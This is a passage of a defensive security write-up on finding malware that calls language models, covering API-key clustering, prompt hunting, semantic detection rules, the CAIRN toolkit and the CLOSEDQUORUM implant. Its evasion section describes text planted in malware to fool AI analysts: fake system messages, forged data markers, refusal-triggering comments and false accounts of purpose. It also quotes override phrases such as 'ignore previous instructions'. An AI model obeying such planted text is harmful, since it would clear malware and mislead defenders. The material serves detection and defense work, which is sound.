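This method would rank malware with a single key, such as PROMPTFLUX, near the bottom, among thousands of ordinary apps. The number of keys is a reasonable way to decide which files to read first, but a low number is a poor reason to discard a file. SentinelLABS itself called the method "effective but inefficient", because it took a lot of time to work out what each group of files was for.

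Grouping by identical sets of keys also separates files that belong together. A new version of E with a 41st key would form its own group. An analyst could instead group any files that share a key, but two unrelated attackers may have taken the same key from the same leak. Other people could also have used LameHug's leaked keys.

A measure of overlap avoids both problems. The analyst divides the number of keys that two files share by the number of distinct keys across both files. For E and its new version, this is 40/41, or about 0.98. For E and an unrelated program whose only key is one of the 40, it is 1/40, or 0.025. A threshold of 0.5 would group E with its new version but not with the unrelated program.

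Once an analyst has identified one malicious file, they can search for other files that contain its API keys. A key is long and random, so two files that contain the same one almost certainly got it from a common source. A rule that lists the exact keys will find other versions of the malware even if the author has rewritten the rest of the code. It also returns far fewer harmless files than a rule that matches the provider's general key format.

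### Reporting and revoking a key

Defenders can also use a key found in a malicious file to interfere with the malware. If the provider revokes the key, its server refuses the program's requests, and the program gets no commands or code. This works on every infected machine at once, including those the defenders don't know about.

How an outsider can get a key revoked depends on the provider. OpenAI has a web address for reporting compromised keys, and GitGuardian's tool can send a report there with only the key and the reporter's email address. OpenAI revokes the key some time after the report. To revoke a Claude key, the same tool needs an admin key from the organization that owns the leaked one. An analyst who finds a Claude key in malware won't have that admin key and has to contact Anthropic instead. GitHub reports keys in public code directly to the providers in its partner program,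 which include Anthropic, but that doesn't help with a key in a compiled program on VirusTotal. Google says its systems quickly block the new Gemini keys when they detect a leak.

It can help to check whether a key works before reporting it. GitGuardian's tool makes 14 requests to OpenAI to gather information about a key without putting it to real use, such as listing the available models and looking up the account. The account details may help identify the victim of the theft. But these checks can fail. Until late November 2026, GitGuardian tested Claude keys by calling a service that Anthropic had retired. The service returned an error even for valid keys, and GitGuardian reported that it couldn't check them.

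Analysts also have to consider when to report a key. If they want to record the model's answers, they have to run the malware before the provider revokes the key, but the attackers can keep using it until then.

Even revoking a key may not disable it immediately. In each of ten trials, the security company Aikido created and deleted a Google key, then sent three to five requests per second with the deleted key until Google's servers stopped accepting it. Enterprise DNA's *Google API keys active 23 minutes after deletion* (2026) reports that this took up to 23 minutes. LameHug needs only two answers from its model, so a copy that started during those minutes could finish its work.

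Redundant keys are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that each of LameHug's 284 keys has a 99% chance of having been revoked, independently of the others. The chance that all 284 have been revoked is 0.99^284, or about 6%, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one key still works and the malware can run.

This calculation assumes that one sample can draw on all 284 keys, but SentinelLABS counted them across all its samples. If the 17 it listed divided the keys evenly, with no overlap, each would have about 17. If the roughly 270 keys that Simonovich counted all came from the four samples in that analysis, at least one sample must contain 68 or more. The table gives the probability that a sample has a working key in each case:

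| Keys in one sample | Each key dead with probability 0.99 | Each key dead with probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 16% | 1.7% |
| 68 | 50% | 6.6% |
| 284 | 94% | 25% |

If the provider revokes 99.9% of the keys instead of 99%, the chance that a sample with 284 keys has at least one that still works falls from 94% to 25%. These figures assume that each key is revoked independently, which is doubtful because the keys came from one leak. If Hugging Face obtained the leaked list, it could revoke every key on it at once, and the sample would have no working key. The program must also try another key after each refusal. With 99% of the keys revoked, it might send dozens of failed requests before one succeeds, which someone monitoring the network could notice.

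Some malware can keep running without a working API key. A criminal seller calling itself WraithTools offers a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator) named x47.c. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of its modules sends information about the infected machine to xAI's Grok model, which chooses from a fixed list of ways to stay hidden. If the call fails, the program makes the choice locally, so revoking the key would cut off the model but not stop the malware. This description relies on the seller's advertisement and documentation, which the security company Qrator studied, so it may exaggerate what the botnet can do.

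### The trade in stolen access

Revocation also matters less if attackers can easily get new keys, and in 2026 they have many sources. Security companies call the theft of access to models "LLMjacking". According to Sysdig, a cloud security company, it emerged in May 2024 and has since grown into a large underground market for stolen access.

The news site Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026, and that sellers in one large campaign offered access at 40% to 60% below retail. The price could have doubled because more people want stolen accounts or because fewer are for sale, so the increase doesn't show whether the supply is growing.

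The discount is probably a minor attraction for someone writing LLM-enabled malware, because a program like LameHug sends two short requests per victim, which cost very little at full price. The main benefit of a stolen key is that the provider traces the requests to somebody else's account.

The victims' bills suggest that most thieves want the computing power itself. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and a total of $1 million at some organizations. One developer who normally paid $180 a month reported a bill of $82,314 for two days in February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that attackers had stolen a key from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and used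 $600,000 in credits. A thief who spends this much is likely to attract the owner's attention, whereas malware that makes a few cheap requests could use a stolen key for much longer before anyone noticed.

Many stolen credentials aren't the kind of API key that the rules above match. In the attacks that Google and Mandiant investigated, attackers most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud identity token, such as a service account key or the token that keeps a user logged in. They then used the victim's cloud account to reach its models. One group, which Google calls UNC6993, used a fake portal to get users to paste in their active access tokens for a model service. Malware that carried credentials of this kind could call a model without containing `sk-ant-api03`, `T3BlbkFJ` or any other model provider's marker. Analysts would need separate rules for cloud credentials, and those would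 also match much software that never calls a model.

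## Matching prompts and judging what they are for

An analyst can learn what a program uses a language model for by reading its prompts, because the author has to describe the task in ordinary language. An API key shows only that the program can reach a model. One of PromptLock's prompts has the model summarize the victim's files, "determining if there is sensitive information or PII in these files" (PII is personally identifiable information). Another has it suggest whether the machine is a personal computer, a server or an industrial controller. From these two prompts, an analyst can guess a lot about the program before looking at its code. SentinelLABS therefore searched programs and scripts for prompts as well as keys.

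### From a match to a ranked list

The prompt hunt had four steps:

1. Search files for the structure of chat messages and for phrasings that are common in prompts.
2. Extract the prompt from each matching file.
3. Have a language model score the prompt as malicious or benign.
4. Read the prompts with the highest scores.

In a script, the first two steps are fairly easy because each message has a `role` label and a `content` label, and the prompt is the quoted text after `content`. In a compiled program, a software library may add those labels, so the prompt can be elsewhere in the file with no label near it. Common phrasings are more useful than labels there. Many prompts begin with "You are a", and many end with an instruction about format, such as LameHug's "Return only commands", though harmless software contains such instructions too.

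It can also be hard to tell where a prompt ends. Go programs store their strings end to end, so a tool that extracts a prompt may also pick up error messages or file names. The extracted text is often a template, with placeholders that the program fills in at run time. PromptLock's upload prompt has placeholders for the server, a session key and the file name, so static analysis of the prompt reveals the task but not where the files go.

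SentinelLABS scored the prompts with what it calls a "lightweight LLM classifier". It doesn't name the model or publish the scoring instructions, the error rates or the number of prompts scored. It says only that skimming the top of the ranking turned up "a large quantity of LLM enabled malware".

Error rates matter a great deal because malicious prompts are rare. Suppose a search extracts 10,000 prompts, 20 of them malicious, and the model flags 90% of the malicious prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 malicious prompts and about 200 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flagged prompts are false alarms. If it flags only 0.2% of the harmless prompts, the false alarms fall to about 20. An analyst can cope with either list, but might stop reading the longer one before reaching most of the malware.

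Published figures from a similar system give some idea of the workload. The security company Nextron Systems scans new software packages and browser extensions for malicious code of any kind, using YARA rules and other checks. According to the company's *From 114,000 OSS Artifacts to 100 Analyst Reviews a Day* (2026), about 4,618 of the 114,000 packages that arrive each day match at least one rule. A language model then reads each matching string with 2,048 bytes of the surrounding text (about 350 English words). It clears about 4,500 packages and sends the other 100 or so to an analyst.

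The model costs Nextron $2.88 a day, or about six hundredths of a cent per package. At that price, scoring all 10,000 matches from a full VirusTotal retrohunt would cost about $6, so having a model read every extracted prompt is affordable. The number of malicious packages that the system misses is unknown, and a prompt hunt has the same problem for the same two reasons. Nextron points out that a package that matches no rule never reaches the model, and it publishes no error rate for the 4,500 packages that the model clears.

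### What the hunt found

Most of the finds that SentinelLABS describes are tools for attackers or security testers. They include many imitations of WormGPT and generators of shellcode, small pieces of machine code that an attacker gets a vulnerable program to run. Other prompts belonged to agents for breaking into computer networks, and one came from a program that adds security flaws to source code. SentinelLABS also lists a people-search agent that would violate most commercial providers' policies and an assistant for Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Another program had a model operate a web browser, possibly to get past checks for bots.

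These programs call a model, but most would run on the user's own computer, not a victim's, so "a large quantity of LLM enabled malware" seems too strong. The malicious files that SentinelLABS lists belong to three families, and two of them, LameHug and PromptLock, were already public. According to SentinelLABS's written account, the search for keys found the third, MalTerminal. According to the *LABScon25 Replay* summary of Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro's talk, prompt detection and the classifier found it. Both methods could have played a part, since MalTerminal contains a key and prompts. Either way, SentinelLABS names no malware family that only the prompt hunt found.

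### Why intent is hard to judge

The program that adds security flaws has a close counterpart in defensive research. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a system for detecting malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and includes the prompts that its researchers used. One of them starts almost exactly like the flaw-adding program's prompt:

| | Program that adds flaws | *MalGuard* |
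|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a cybersecurity expert specializing in CWE vulnerabilities in codes." | "You are a cybersecurity expert." |
| Task | Add a given type of flaw to secure code | Decide whether Python code is malicious |
| Reply | JSON | JSON |

CWE is a public catalogue of types of software flaws, and JSON is a common format for exchanging data between programs. A rule based on the role or the reply format would match both prompts. Only the task distinguishes them. In the first program, the task comes in a separate message, so a tool that extracts only the system prompt would miss it.

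The first program's purpose is unclear even from its task. An attacker could use it to sabotage a software project, but a researcher could write the same prompt to produce the many pairs of secure and insecure code needed to train a flaw detector. The prompt calls for the altered code and a list of the flaws the model added, which would be a convenient format for training data.

Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, cause the same difficulty. A tester and a criminal may use the same words to request a list of a network's administrators. The tester has the owner's permission, but a file rarely contains evidence of that. Sometimes one person writes both malicious and legitimate tools. Among the scripts related to MalTerminal, SentinelLABS found a scanner called FalconShield that uses GPT to judge whether a Python file is malicious. SentinelLABS thinks MalTerminal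 itself could reasonably be either prototype malware or a tool for authorized testing.

Harmless explanations are often correct. Unit 42 concluded that its collection of AI-related malware consisted overwhelmingly of prototypes, security tests and researchers' submissions.

PromptLock poses the opposite problem, because its prompt about backing up files gives a scoring model little evidence of malice. Wording that gets a request past one model's safety rules can also get it a low score from another model. Scoring all of a file's prompts together helps, since a backup request looks much less innocent next to a prompt for a ransom note. Nextron does something similar when several files in one package match its rules, giving the model all the matches at once.

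A high score is therefore better evidence of what a program can do than of what its author intended. To judge intent, an analyst needs evidence from outside the prompt. LameHug's prompt for a list of running programs could have come from any system administrator, but its decoy documents and leaked keys are hard to explain innocently.

### Matching meaning instead of words

An exact string search finds only wording that the analyst has thought of. A rule for "return only commands" misses "reply with nothing but commands". A regular expression can cover a few variants, but malware developers can phrase a request in too many ways to list.

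Semantic rules match texts by meaning. They use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "return only commands" becomes (0.8, 0.6), "reply with nothing but commands" becomes (0.6, 0.8), and "return only unopened items" becomes (0.96, −0.28). Each vector has length 1, so the similarity is a · b. For the first and second texts it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For the first and third it is 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60, even though they share two words. A rule with a threshold of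 0.8 would match the second text but not the third.

Mohamed Nabeel of Palo Alto Networks presented a tool for writing such rules, SYARA ("Super YARA"), at a security conference in 2026. Its documentation, PyPI's *SYARA (Super YARA)*, describes a rule language that closely resembles YARA's but has extra sections for similarity, trained classifiers and questions to a language model. A SYARA rule for prompts like LameHug's might look like this:

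```
rule commands_to_collect_files
{
    strings:
        $s1 = /return only (the )?commands/i
    similarity:
        $s2 = "reply with nothing but commands" threshold=0.8 matcher="sbert" chunker="sentence_chunking"
    llm:
        $s3 = "Does this text request commands that gather files or system details?" llm="gpt-4"
    condition:
        ($s1 or $s2) and $s3
}
```

SYARA starts with the checks that take the least computation. It searches for the string, then compares vectors, and calls the language model only if one of the first two patterns has matched. The `chunker` setting makes it compare one sentence at a time. Without that setting, it would turn the whole prompt into a single vector, and a short instruction at the end of a long prompt might hardly affect the result. SYARA's text rules don't work on program files, so an analyst has to extract the prompts first.

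The abstract of Nabeel's talk gives a detection rate of 98%, a delay of less than 100 milliseconds and a cost of $0.001 per query. *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules* (Nabeel, 2026), a summary of the talk, adds that the approach cost 98.2% less than using a language model alone in a test on 10,000 web addresses. Neither gives a false positive rate, so it is hard to judge how useful the tool would be in a large archive. The saving depends on which model the approach replaces. At $0.001 each, 10,000 queries cost $10, which is more than the roughly $6 it would cost, based on Nextron's prices, to have a cheap model read every match.

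NOVA is a similar rule language that the security researcher Thomas Roccia publishes under the name fr0gger. Its rules have sections for keywords, semantics and language-model questions, and the last two take a threshold, such as 0.6 or 0.7. Nova-Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill*, which documents a tool that uses NOVA to protect AI agents, gives check times of about 1 millisecond for keywords, 50 milliseconds for semantics and 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for a language model. At those speeds, checking 10,000 prompts one after another would take about 10 seconds with keywords, 8 minutes with semantics and 1.4 to 5.6 hours with a language model.

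Analysts can share these rules as they share YARA rules. dogesec, which makes tools for exchanging information about threats, records a NOVA rule alongside a malicious prompt because a pattern matching only the prompt's exact words would miss any rewording. A newer format, Agent Threat Rules, has more than 400 rules for attacks on AI agents, each with its own test cases, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*. Most of the published examples in these languages are for attacks on AI systems, such as attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, so someone hunting for prompts in malware would have to write many of their own rules.

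Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested both kinds of matching on the same texts, looking for text that an attacker had put in a program to mislead an AI analyst. A regular expression had 100% precision and 60% recall, while a small neural network that used a language model's embeddings had 83% precision and 100% recall. These rates correspond to a test set of 41 texts, only 5 of them malicious, so the regular expression missed two and the neural network raised one false alarm.

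In a second, more informative test, Crawford and McClure changed some punctuation in 20 malicious programs. The regular expression then caught none of them, while the neural network still caught all 20. The neural network did much worse against text they had optimized to fool it. An exact rule fails as soon as the malware's author changes the wording. A semantic rule holds up better, but it gives more false alarms and can still fail against a determined attacker.

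### Text written for the analyst's model

Malware authors may try to mislead a model that scores their prompts. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls their attempts to defeat automated AI analysis "AI-analysis evasion".

An early example was a half-finished program named Skynet, which someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained a paragraph telling any model that read the code to forget its instructions, act as a calculator, and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The paragraph was full of spelling mistakes. Check Point Research tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis.

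A year later, the technique appeared in a more capable program. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that steals browser data and passwords and gives its operator a command line on the victim's computer. SentinelLABS links the backdoor with high confidence to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea. Someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal on May 22, 2026, and a month later no static scanner there detected it.

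Gaslight contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of text with 38 fake system messages. An automated analysis tool typically sends its model instructions followed by text from the sample, with markers at the start and end of that text. Gaslight's block imitates such markers, including the word DATA in double curly brackets, so that a model may take the fake messages for output from the tool. The messages report expired tokens, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security problems in the analysis itself. Gaslight's author apparently wanted the model to give up, whereas Skynet's wanted a false verdict. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether Gaslight's messages work.

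Other attackers try to make the scanner's model refuse to continue. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) described a code comment that exploits a model's safety rules. The comment requests instructions for building a nuclear weapon, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026). If the model refuses, it may not read the malicious code after the comment. UAC-0099, a hacking group with links to Russia, used a script containing the comment against targets in Ukraine. A JavaScript package instead repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the limit on how much text a model can read at once.

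Newer models often ignore crude orders, but a believable lie can still mislead them. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 35 malicious programs it had classified correctly. Direct orders changed none of its verdicts to benign, while a false account of the program's purpose changed 30. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called the programs benign, but often rated them suspicious rather than malicious. In a separate run, telling Gemini to distrust claims inside the file only reduced the number of benign verdicts from 29 to 15.

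### Handling the text as data, and searching for it

SentinelLABS advises people who build analysis tools to treat a sample's contents "as adversarial input, never as instructions", and to be ready to keep hostile text away from the model. People hunting for prompts can follow only the first part of this advice, because the model has to read a prompt to score it.

Prompt hunts have this problem even without deliberate deception, because every text they score is an instruction to a model. Given LameHug's prompt, a badly designed scoring tool might get back a list of Windows commands instead of a score. The tool can limit the damage by giving the scoring model no way to run commands and accepting only a number in a fixed range as output. It can also mark the start and end of each extracted text with a random string, because an attacker can copy the usual markers in advance, as Gaslight's author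 did, but can't predict a random one.

Any other reply, including a refusal, should go to an analyst. ESET gives similar advice, according to ITmedia: a missing answer should lead to a further check, and no model should decide alone whether code is safe. A plausible lie can still mislead a model despite these precautions. Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check whatever it can, such as a program's digital signature, and tell the model which claims it has confirmed. That works for a claim about who made a program, but a signature can't confirm that a prompt's stated purpose, such as making backups, is its real one.

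Text aimed at a model also makes a file easier to find if the malware's author stores it in readable form. A YARA rule for "ignore all previous instructions" matches whether or not the text would fool a model, because YARA doesn't follow instructions in the files it scans. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) notes that YARA rules and string extraction still work on spyware that opens with forbidden text.

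*Month of Google TI Search* (Rob_P, 2025) includes a query for Google's threat-intelligence service that searches VirusTotal's AI-written descriptions of files for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "do not analyze". The query also requires the AI's verdict to be malicious, so it can find failed attempts to fool the AI but would miss a file whose text had led the AI to call it harmless. A YARA search avoids this problem because it checks the file itself.

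Such phrases can also connect samples, because attackers copy them from one another. Cisco Talos, whose CAIRN toolkit searches for these phrases, traced one of them to an instructor who teaches people to simulate attacks. The phrase turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). A shared phrase is therefore weaker evidence of a common author than a shared API key is of a common source.

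To tell files like Gaslight from LLM-enabled malware, an analyst has to check whether the program sends the text anywhere. The quickest clue is whether the file also contains the address of a model.

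## Matching endpoints, model names and combinations of traces

A program that calls a model needs an address to send its requests to, and the address is often readable in the file. The file may also contain the name of a model, of a software library for calling models, or of a program that runs models on the user's own hardware. These traces are short fixed strings, so YARA can search for them quickly, but ordinary software contains them too.

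### What each trace is worth

| Trace | Examples | Harmless files that contain it | Malware that a rule for it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | `api.openai.com`, `api.deepseek.com` | Any app with a built-in chatbot | Programs that reach the model through another company |
| Request path | `/v1/chat/completions` | The same apps, and tools that monitor them | Programs that use a provider's own, different path |
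| Model name | `gemini-1.5-flash-latest` | Settings menus, price lists | Programs that use a newer model |
| Client library | `openai`, `langchain`, `litellm` | Python scripts for almost any AI task | Programs that build the request themselves |
| Local model software | `ollama`, `llama.cpp`, `vllm` | Desktop apps for running open models | Programs that call an online model |

The path `/v1/chat/completions` covers the most providers. OpenAI introduced it, and according to the cloud and security company Akamai, other services such as Hugging Face and OpenRouter quickly copied it for compatibility. LameHug used this path to reach its model on Hugging Face. A rule for the path can therefore find malware that uses a provider the analyst has never heard of, but it would probably miss PROMPTFLUX, because Google's own interface for Gemini uses a different path. Programs sometimes store the domain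 and the path separately, so it's safer for a rule to look for each of them than for the whole address.

A full model name such as `gemini-1.5-flash-latest` hardly ever appears by chance, but it goes out of date within months. A shorter string such as `gemini` also matches unrelated text, such as horoscopes. A model's name can also appear in malware that never calls the model. Arctic Wolf found filenames derived from DeepSeek among malicious scripts and took them as a sign that attackers had used the model to write the code. A full model name also helps to date a file, because the author can't have added it before the model had that name.

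Library names are even less informative about a compiled program, because PyInstaller, which LameHug's author used, puts a Python program and all its dependencies into one package, according to the software-checking service Spectra Assure. A harmless photo editor could include OpenAI's library for a feature that few people use. The library contains OpenAI's domain and a long list of model names, but PyInstaller compresses most of this code, so YARA may find only the names of the bundled modules.

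The names of local model software help find programs with no commercial key, such as PromptLock, which uses Ollama, but many hobbyists' programs use Ollama too.

Two public rules show how little a single trace establishes. MalwareBazaar, a site where researchers share malware samples, lists a rule called LLM_API_OpenAI, dated July 14, 2026, with the description "References OpenAI API endpoints or key material". It also lists a companion rule for Gemini, by the same author and with the same date, whose description refers to PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, both of which call Gemini. Google's team found PROMPTFLUX through a similar kind of search, while scanning VirusTotal uploads for particular code, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025).

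These descriptions are right to use the word "references", because a file can refer to an API without calling it. A program that steals OpenAI keys might contain OpenAI's domain only to check whether the stolen keys work, and a firewall might contain it in a list of sites to block. Each rule's MalwareBazaar entry records one sighting but lists no matching sample, so there's no evidence yet of how precise either rule is.

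### An address with no model behind it

Attackers can also put a model's address in a file as a disguise. While looking for new uses of language models in malware, Akamai found a Windows program that several YARA rules already matched. The program first tries to connect to a fixed IP address. If that fails, it sends web requests to a server in Tencent's cloud, at the path `/v1/chat/completions`.

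The program's requests contained a string that looked like Base64. Akamai decoded it and XORed the result with the byte 0xBB, which produced what looked like a first survey of the victim's machine. The requests had no "Authorization" header with an API key, no model name and no list of messages.

XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever the bits differ. The letter A is 01000001 and 0xBB is 10111011, so the result is 11111010. Applying XOR with 0xBB again restores the letter A, so the program and its server can use the same operation to hide and recover text.

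The server's replies also use XOR and Base64, and they contain instructions rather than a model's answer. The program accepts more than 25 instructions, including ones to take a screenshot, delete a file or create a new administrator account. It's a conventional remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. Akamai guesses that the attackers chose the path to make the traffic look like that of a legitimate AI application. It acknowledges that the attackers could in theory have both a model and the prompt on their server. But the program itself sends no prompt and doesn't accept a normal model reply.

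Although this file is malware, it's a false positive in a hunt for LLM-enabled malware. Each further sign that the file is malicious makes the mistake harder to notice.

A rule that required both the path and the word "messages" would probably have excluded the trojan. It would also miss some programs that do call a model. When Akamai looked at 151 such endpoints among its customers, all the traffic resembled the standard format, but some of it used "query" instead of "messages".

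Even a provider's real address doesn't prove that malware uses a language model, because a service that stores and returns text can pass along an attacker's messages without a model writing any of them. Akamai mentions SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators used OpenAI's API for command and control (C2), the channel through which malware receives instructions and sends back results.

### Which combinations help

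Requiring several traces can remove most of the false matches, but only if the traces don't usually appear together in harmless software. Suppose OpenAI's domain appears in 5,000 harmless programs and 10 LLM-enabled malicious ones in an archive. A rule that matches only the domain returns all 5,010 files, so its precision is 0.2%.

An analyst might also require the file to contain a model name. If 90% of the harmless programs contain one, because the domain and the names came with the same library, the rule still returns 4,510 files and its precision barely changes.

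Now suppose the second condition is code for extracting saved passwords. If 10 of the harmless programs and 8 of the malicious ones contain such code, the rule returns 18 files, with a precision of 44%. Recall falls to 80%, since the rule misses two malicious programs that do something other than steal passwords.

The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two conditions is real. A domain, a path and a model name are all evidence that the program may be able to call a model, while password-stealing code is evidence of the program's purpose. A prompt is better evidence than either because it can connect that ability to the purpose, by showing what the program would use the model to do.

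### How CAIRN combines traces

Cisco Talos released CAIRN (Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network), its open-source toolkit for this kind of search, on September 22, 2026. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes an unrelated Cairn, an AI agent framework that attackers used to break into organizations.

CAIRN never downloads or runs a suspicious file. It works on metadata, which here means information that other tools have already recorded about the file, such as its text strings, the web addresses in it, the labels that antivirus scanners gave it, and its behavior in a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious programs). The search starts with up to 24 acquisition filters, each for a different type of trace. Fetterman describes five of them:

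- `provider-api-integration` looks for the domains of model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google.
- `python-ai-scripts` looks for Python files that import libraries such as `langchain`, `litellm` or `openai`.
- `local-llm-runtime` looks for signs of a model running on the machine itself, such as `ollama` or `gguf`, a file format for models.
- `ai-analysis-evasion` looks for text that addresses an AI analyst.
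- `agentic-tooling` looks for the syntax that models use to call other software, such as `tool_call`, together with terms for offensive capabilities.

Four of these need only one type of trace, so they will match a lot of harmless software. The last requires a combination from the start, presumably because tool calls are common in ordinary AI agents.

Sandbox records give CAIRN an advantage over a plain YARA search. If a program assembles a provider's domain from pieces while it runs, the domain isn't in the file, but the sandbox may have recorded the connection. So it relies partly on dynamic analysis, even though its user never runs anything. CAIRN also depends on the earlier tools and misses any prompt they failed to extract.

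CAIRN stores the results in a SQLite database, an ordinary database in a single file, and automatically applies YARA rules to each new entry. The rules have three tiers:

1. Tier 1 matches basic traces, such as an endpoint or tool-call syntax. A match means only that AI-related strings are present.
2. Tier 2 looks for combinations that suggest the program puts AI to operational use, for example traces of AI alongside a known C2 method.
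3. Tier 3 matches the confirmed fingerprints of a named malware family.

The two rules on MalwareBazaar would belong in tier 1. Akamai's trojan could pass tier 1 because of its path, and might reach tier 2 since it has a C2 channel. A tier 2 match is therefore a good reason to look at a file, but it doesn't prove that the file calls a model. Because Talos defines AI-integrated malware broadly, even a correct tier 2 match isn't always LLM-enabled malware.

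Tier 3 is much more reliable, but it recognizes only families that somebody has already studied. The first two tiers have to detect unknown families, and an analyst has to finish identifying them.

CAIRN has four analysis strategies for that work, and Fetterman says a hunt usually combines several. Three of them are surface expansion, which looks for unknown samples; pivoting, which starts from a known sample and looks for related ones; and corpus analysis, which looks for patterns across the whole database.

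Suppose an analyst starts with surface expansion, searching for provider domains, and finds one strange file with a prompt about stealing passwords. The analyst then pivots by looking for other files from the same uploader, or with the same import hash, a fingerprint of the list of outside functions that a Windows program uses, and finds two older versions. Finally, the analyst compares prompts across the whole database and finds a fourth file whose prompt is similar in meaning but different in wording. CAIRN can draw these connections as a graph, with links for shared uploaders, import hashes, domains and AI providers.

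Some of these links are much weaker than others. Thousands of unrelated programs use the same AI provider, and many programs written in Go have nearly identical import lists. A shared uploader means little if it's a security company with samples from many sources. It's best to treat the graph as a list of files to compare.

### CLOSEDQUORUM

The first find that Talos published from CAIRN was CLOSEDQUORUM, a 16.4-megabyte Windows program written in Go. Its purpose is to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, calls it the first publicly documented Windows implant that leaves its tactical C2 decisions to a panel of commercial models. (An implant is malware that stays on a computer to carry out further actions.)

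CLOSEDQUORUM sends a prompt to as many as four models in turn (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini), whereas most malware of this type connects to the attacker's server and waits for a person to send instructions. The prompt is readable in the file. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, it describes each model as an "advanced malware strategist" and requires it to "provide ONLY executable decisions". Each model must reply with a JSON object naming an action from a fixed menu, which includes "steal", "inject" (put code into another running program) and "persist" (make the malware survive a restart).

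CLOSEDQUORUM counts the replies as votes and carries out the action with the most. In a tie it follows DeepSeek's choice. If DeepSeek has refused, is unavailable or has sent something other than the expected JSON, it follows Qwen's, then Mistral's, then Gemini's. Three invented rounds show how this works:

| DeepSeek | Qwen | Mistral | Gemini | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steal | persist | persist | inject | persist, by two votes to one and one |
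| steal | persist | persist | steal | steal, because DeepSeek decides the tie |
| refuses | persist | inject | steal | persist, because Qwen decides the tie |

If the result is "steal", the program runs three functions named `lsassDump`, `dumpBrowserCredentials` and `extractCryptoWallets`. The first copies login credentials from the memory of a Windows security process, the second copies credentials saved in browsers, and the third extracts cryptocurrency wallets. The program encrypts the stolen data and posts it to the attacker's channel on Discord, a chat service, through a webhook (a web address that accepts automated messages). It also posts the models' decisions and reasoning there.

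LameHug's model writes commands, whereas CLOSEDQUORUM's models only choose among functions that the malware's author has already written. This helps defenders, because all the malicious code is in the file, where an ordinary signature can match it. The attacker benefits because nobody has to sit at a keyboard or run a server. But a few lines of conventional code could probably choose among three actions about as well, and would never refuse or reach a usage limit.

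A search for API keys could easily miss CLOSEDQUORUM. The build that Talos found in public distribution has placeholders where the four keys and the Discord webhook should be. Development builds show that the author's build process inserts real credentials at compile time. Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026) reports that this points to a customized copy for each operator, and Talos believes the developer meant to offer the program to other criminals as a service.

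A rule for `sk-ant-api03` and `T3BlbkFJ` would miss even a copy with working keys, since none of the four providers is Anthropic or OpenAI. Grouping files by their keys, which worked for LameHug, would separate the copies of different customers, because each customer would have different keys. The prompt and the providers' addresses don't depend on the customer, so analysts can use them to find the public build and link it to later copies.

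Using the details that Talos published, an analyst could write a rule like this one:

```
rule model_call_with_theft_code
{
    strings:
        $api1 = "api.deepseek.com"
        $api2 = "generativelanguage.googleapis.com"
        $api3 = "/chat/completions"
        $prompt = "malware strategist" nocase
        $theft1 = "lsassDump"
        $theft2 = "dumpBrowserCredentials"
        $theft3 = "extractCryptoWallets"
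    condition:
        any of ($api*) and ($prompt or 2 of ($theft*))
}
```

The rule should match CLOSEDQUORUM with or without working keys, as long as the addresses are readable. It would still match if the author reworded the prompt or renamed the functions, but not if the author did both. It's far too specific for other families. A broader version could replace the function names with `Login Data`, the name of the file where Chrome stores passwords. That would match many more password stealers, but also some backup programs and browser import tools.

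It is unclear how dangerous CLOSEDQUORUM is. Talos worked out the whole decision loop by static analysis, but it could not watch the program run from start to finish because of the placeholders, and it has not confirmed that anyone has used the program in an attack. Talos connected the developer to criminal forum posts, going back to 2025, about payment card fraud, so the program seems unlikely to be a researcher's prototype. In the notes to the Beers with Talos podcast episode *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, Talos concedes that establishing whether the AI in such malware works takes more investigation than finding it.

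### A program that a library rule would miss

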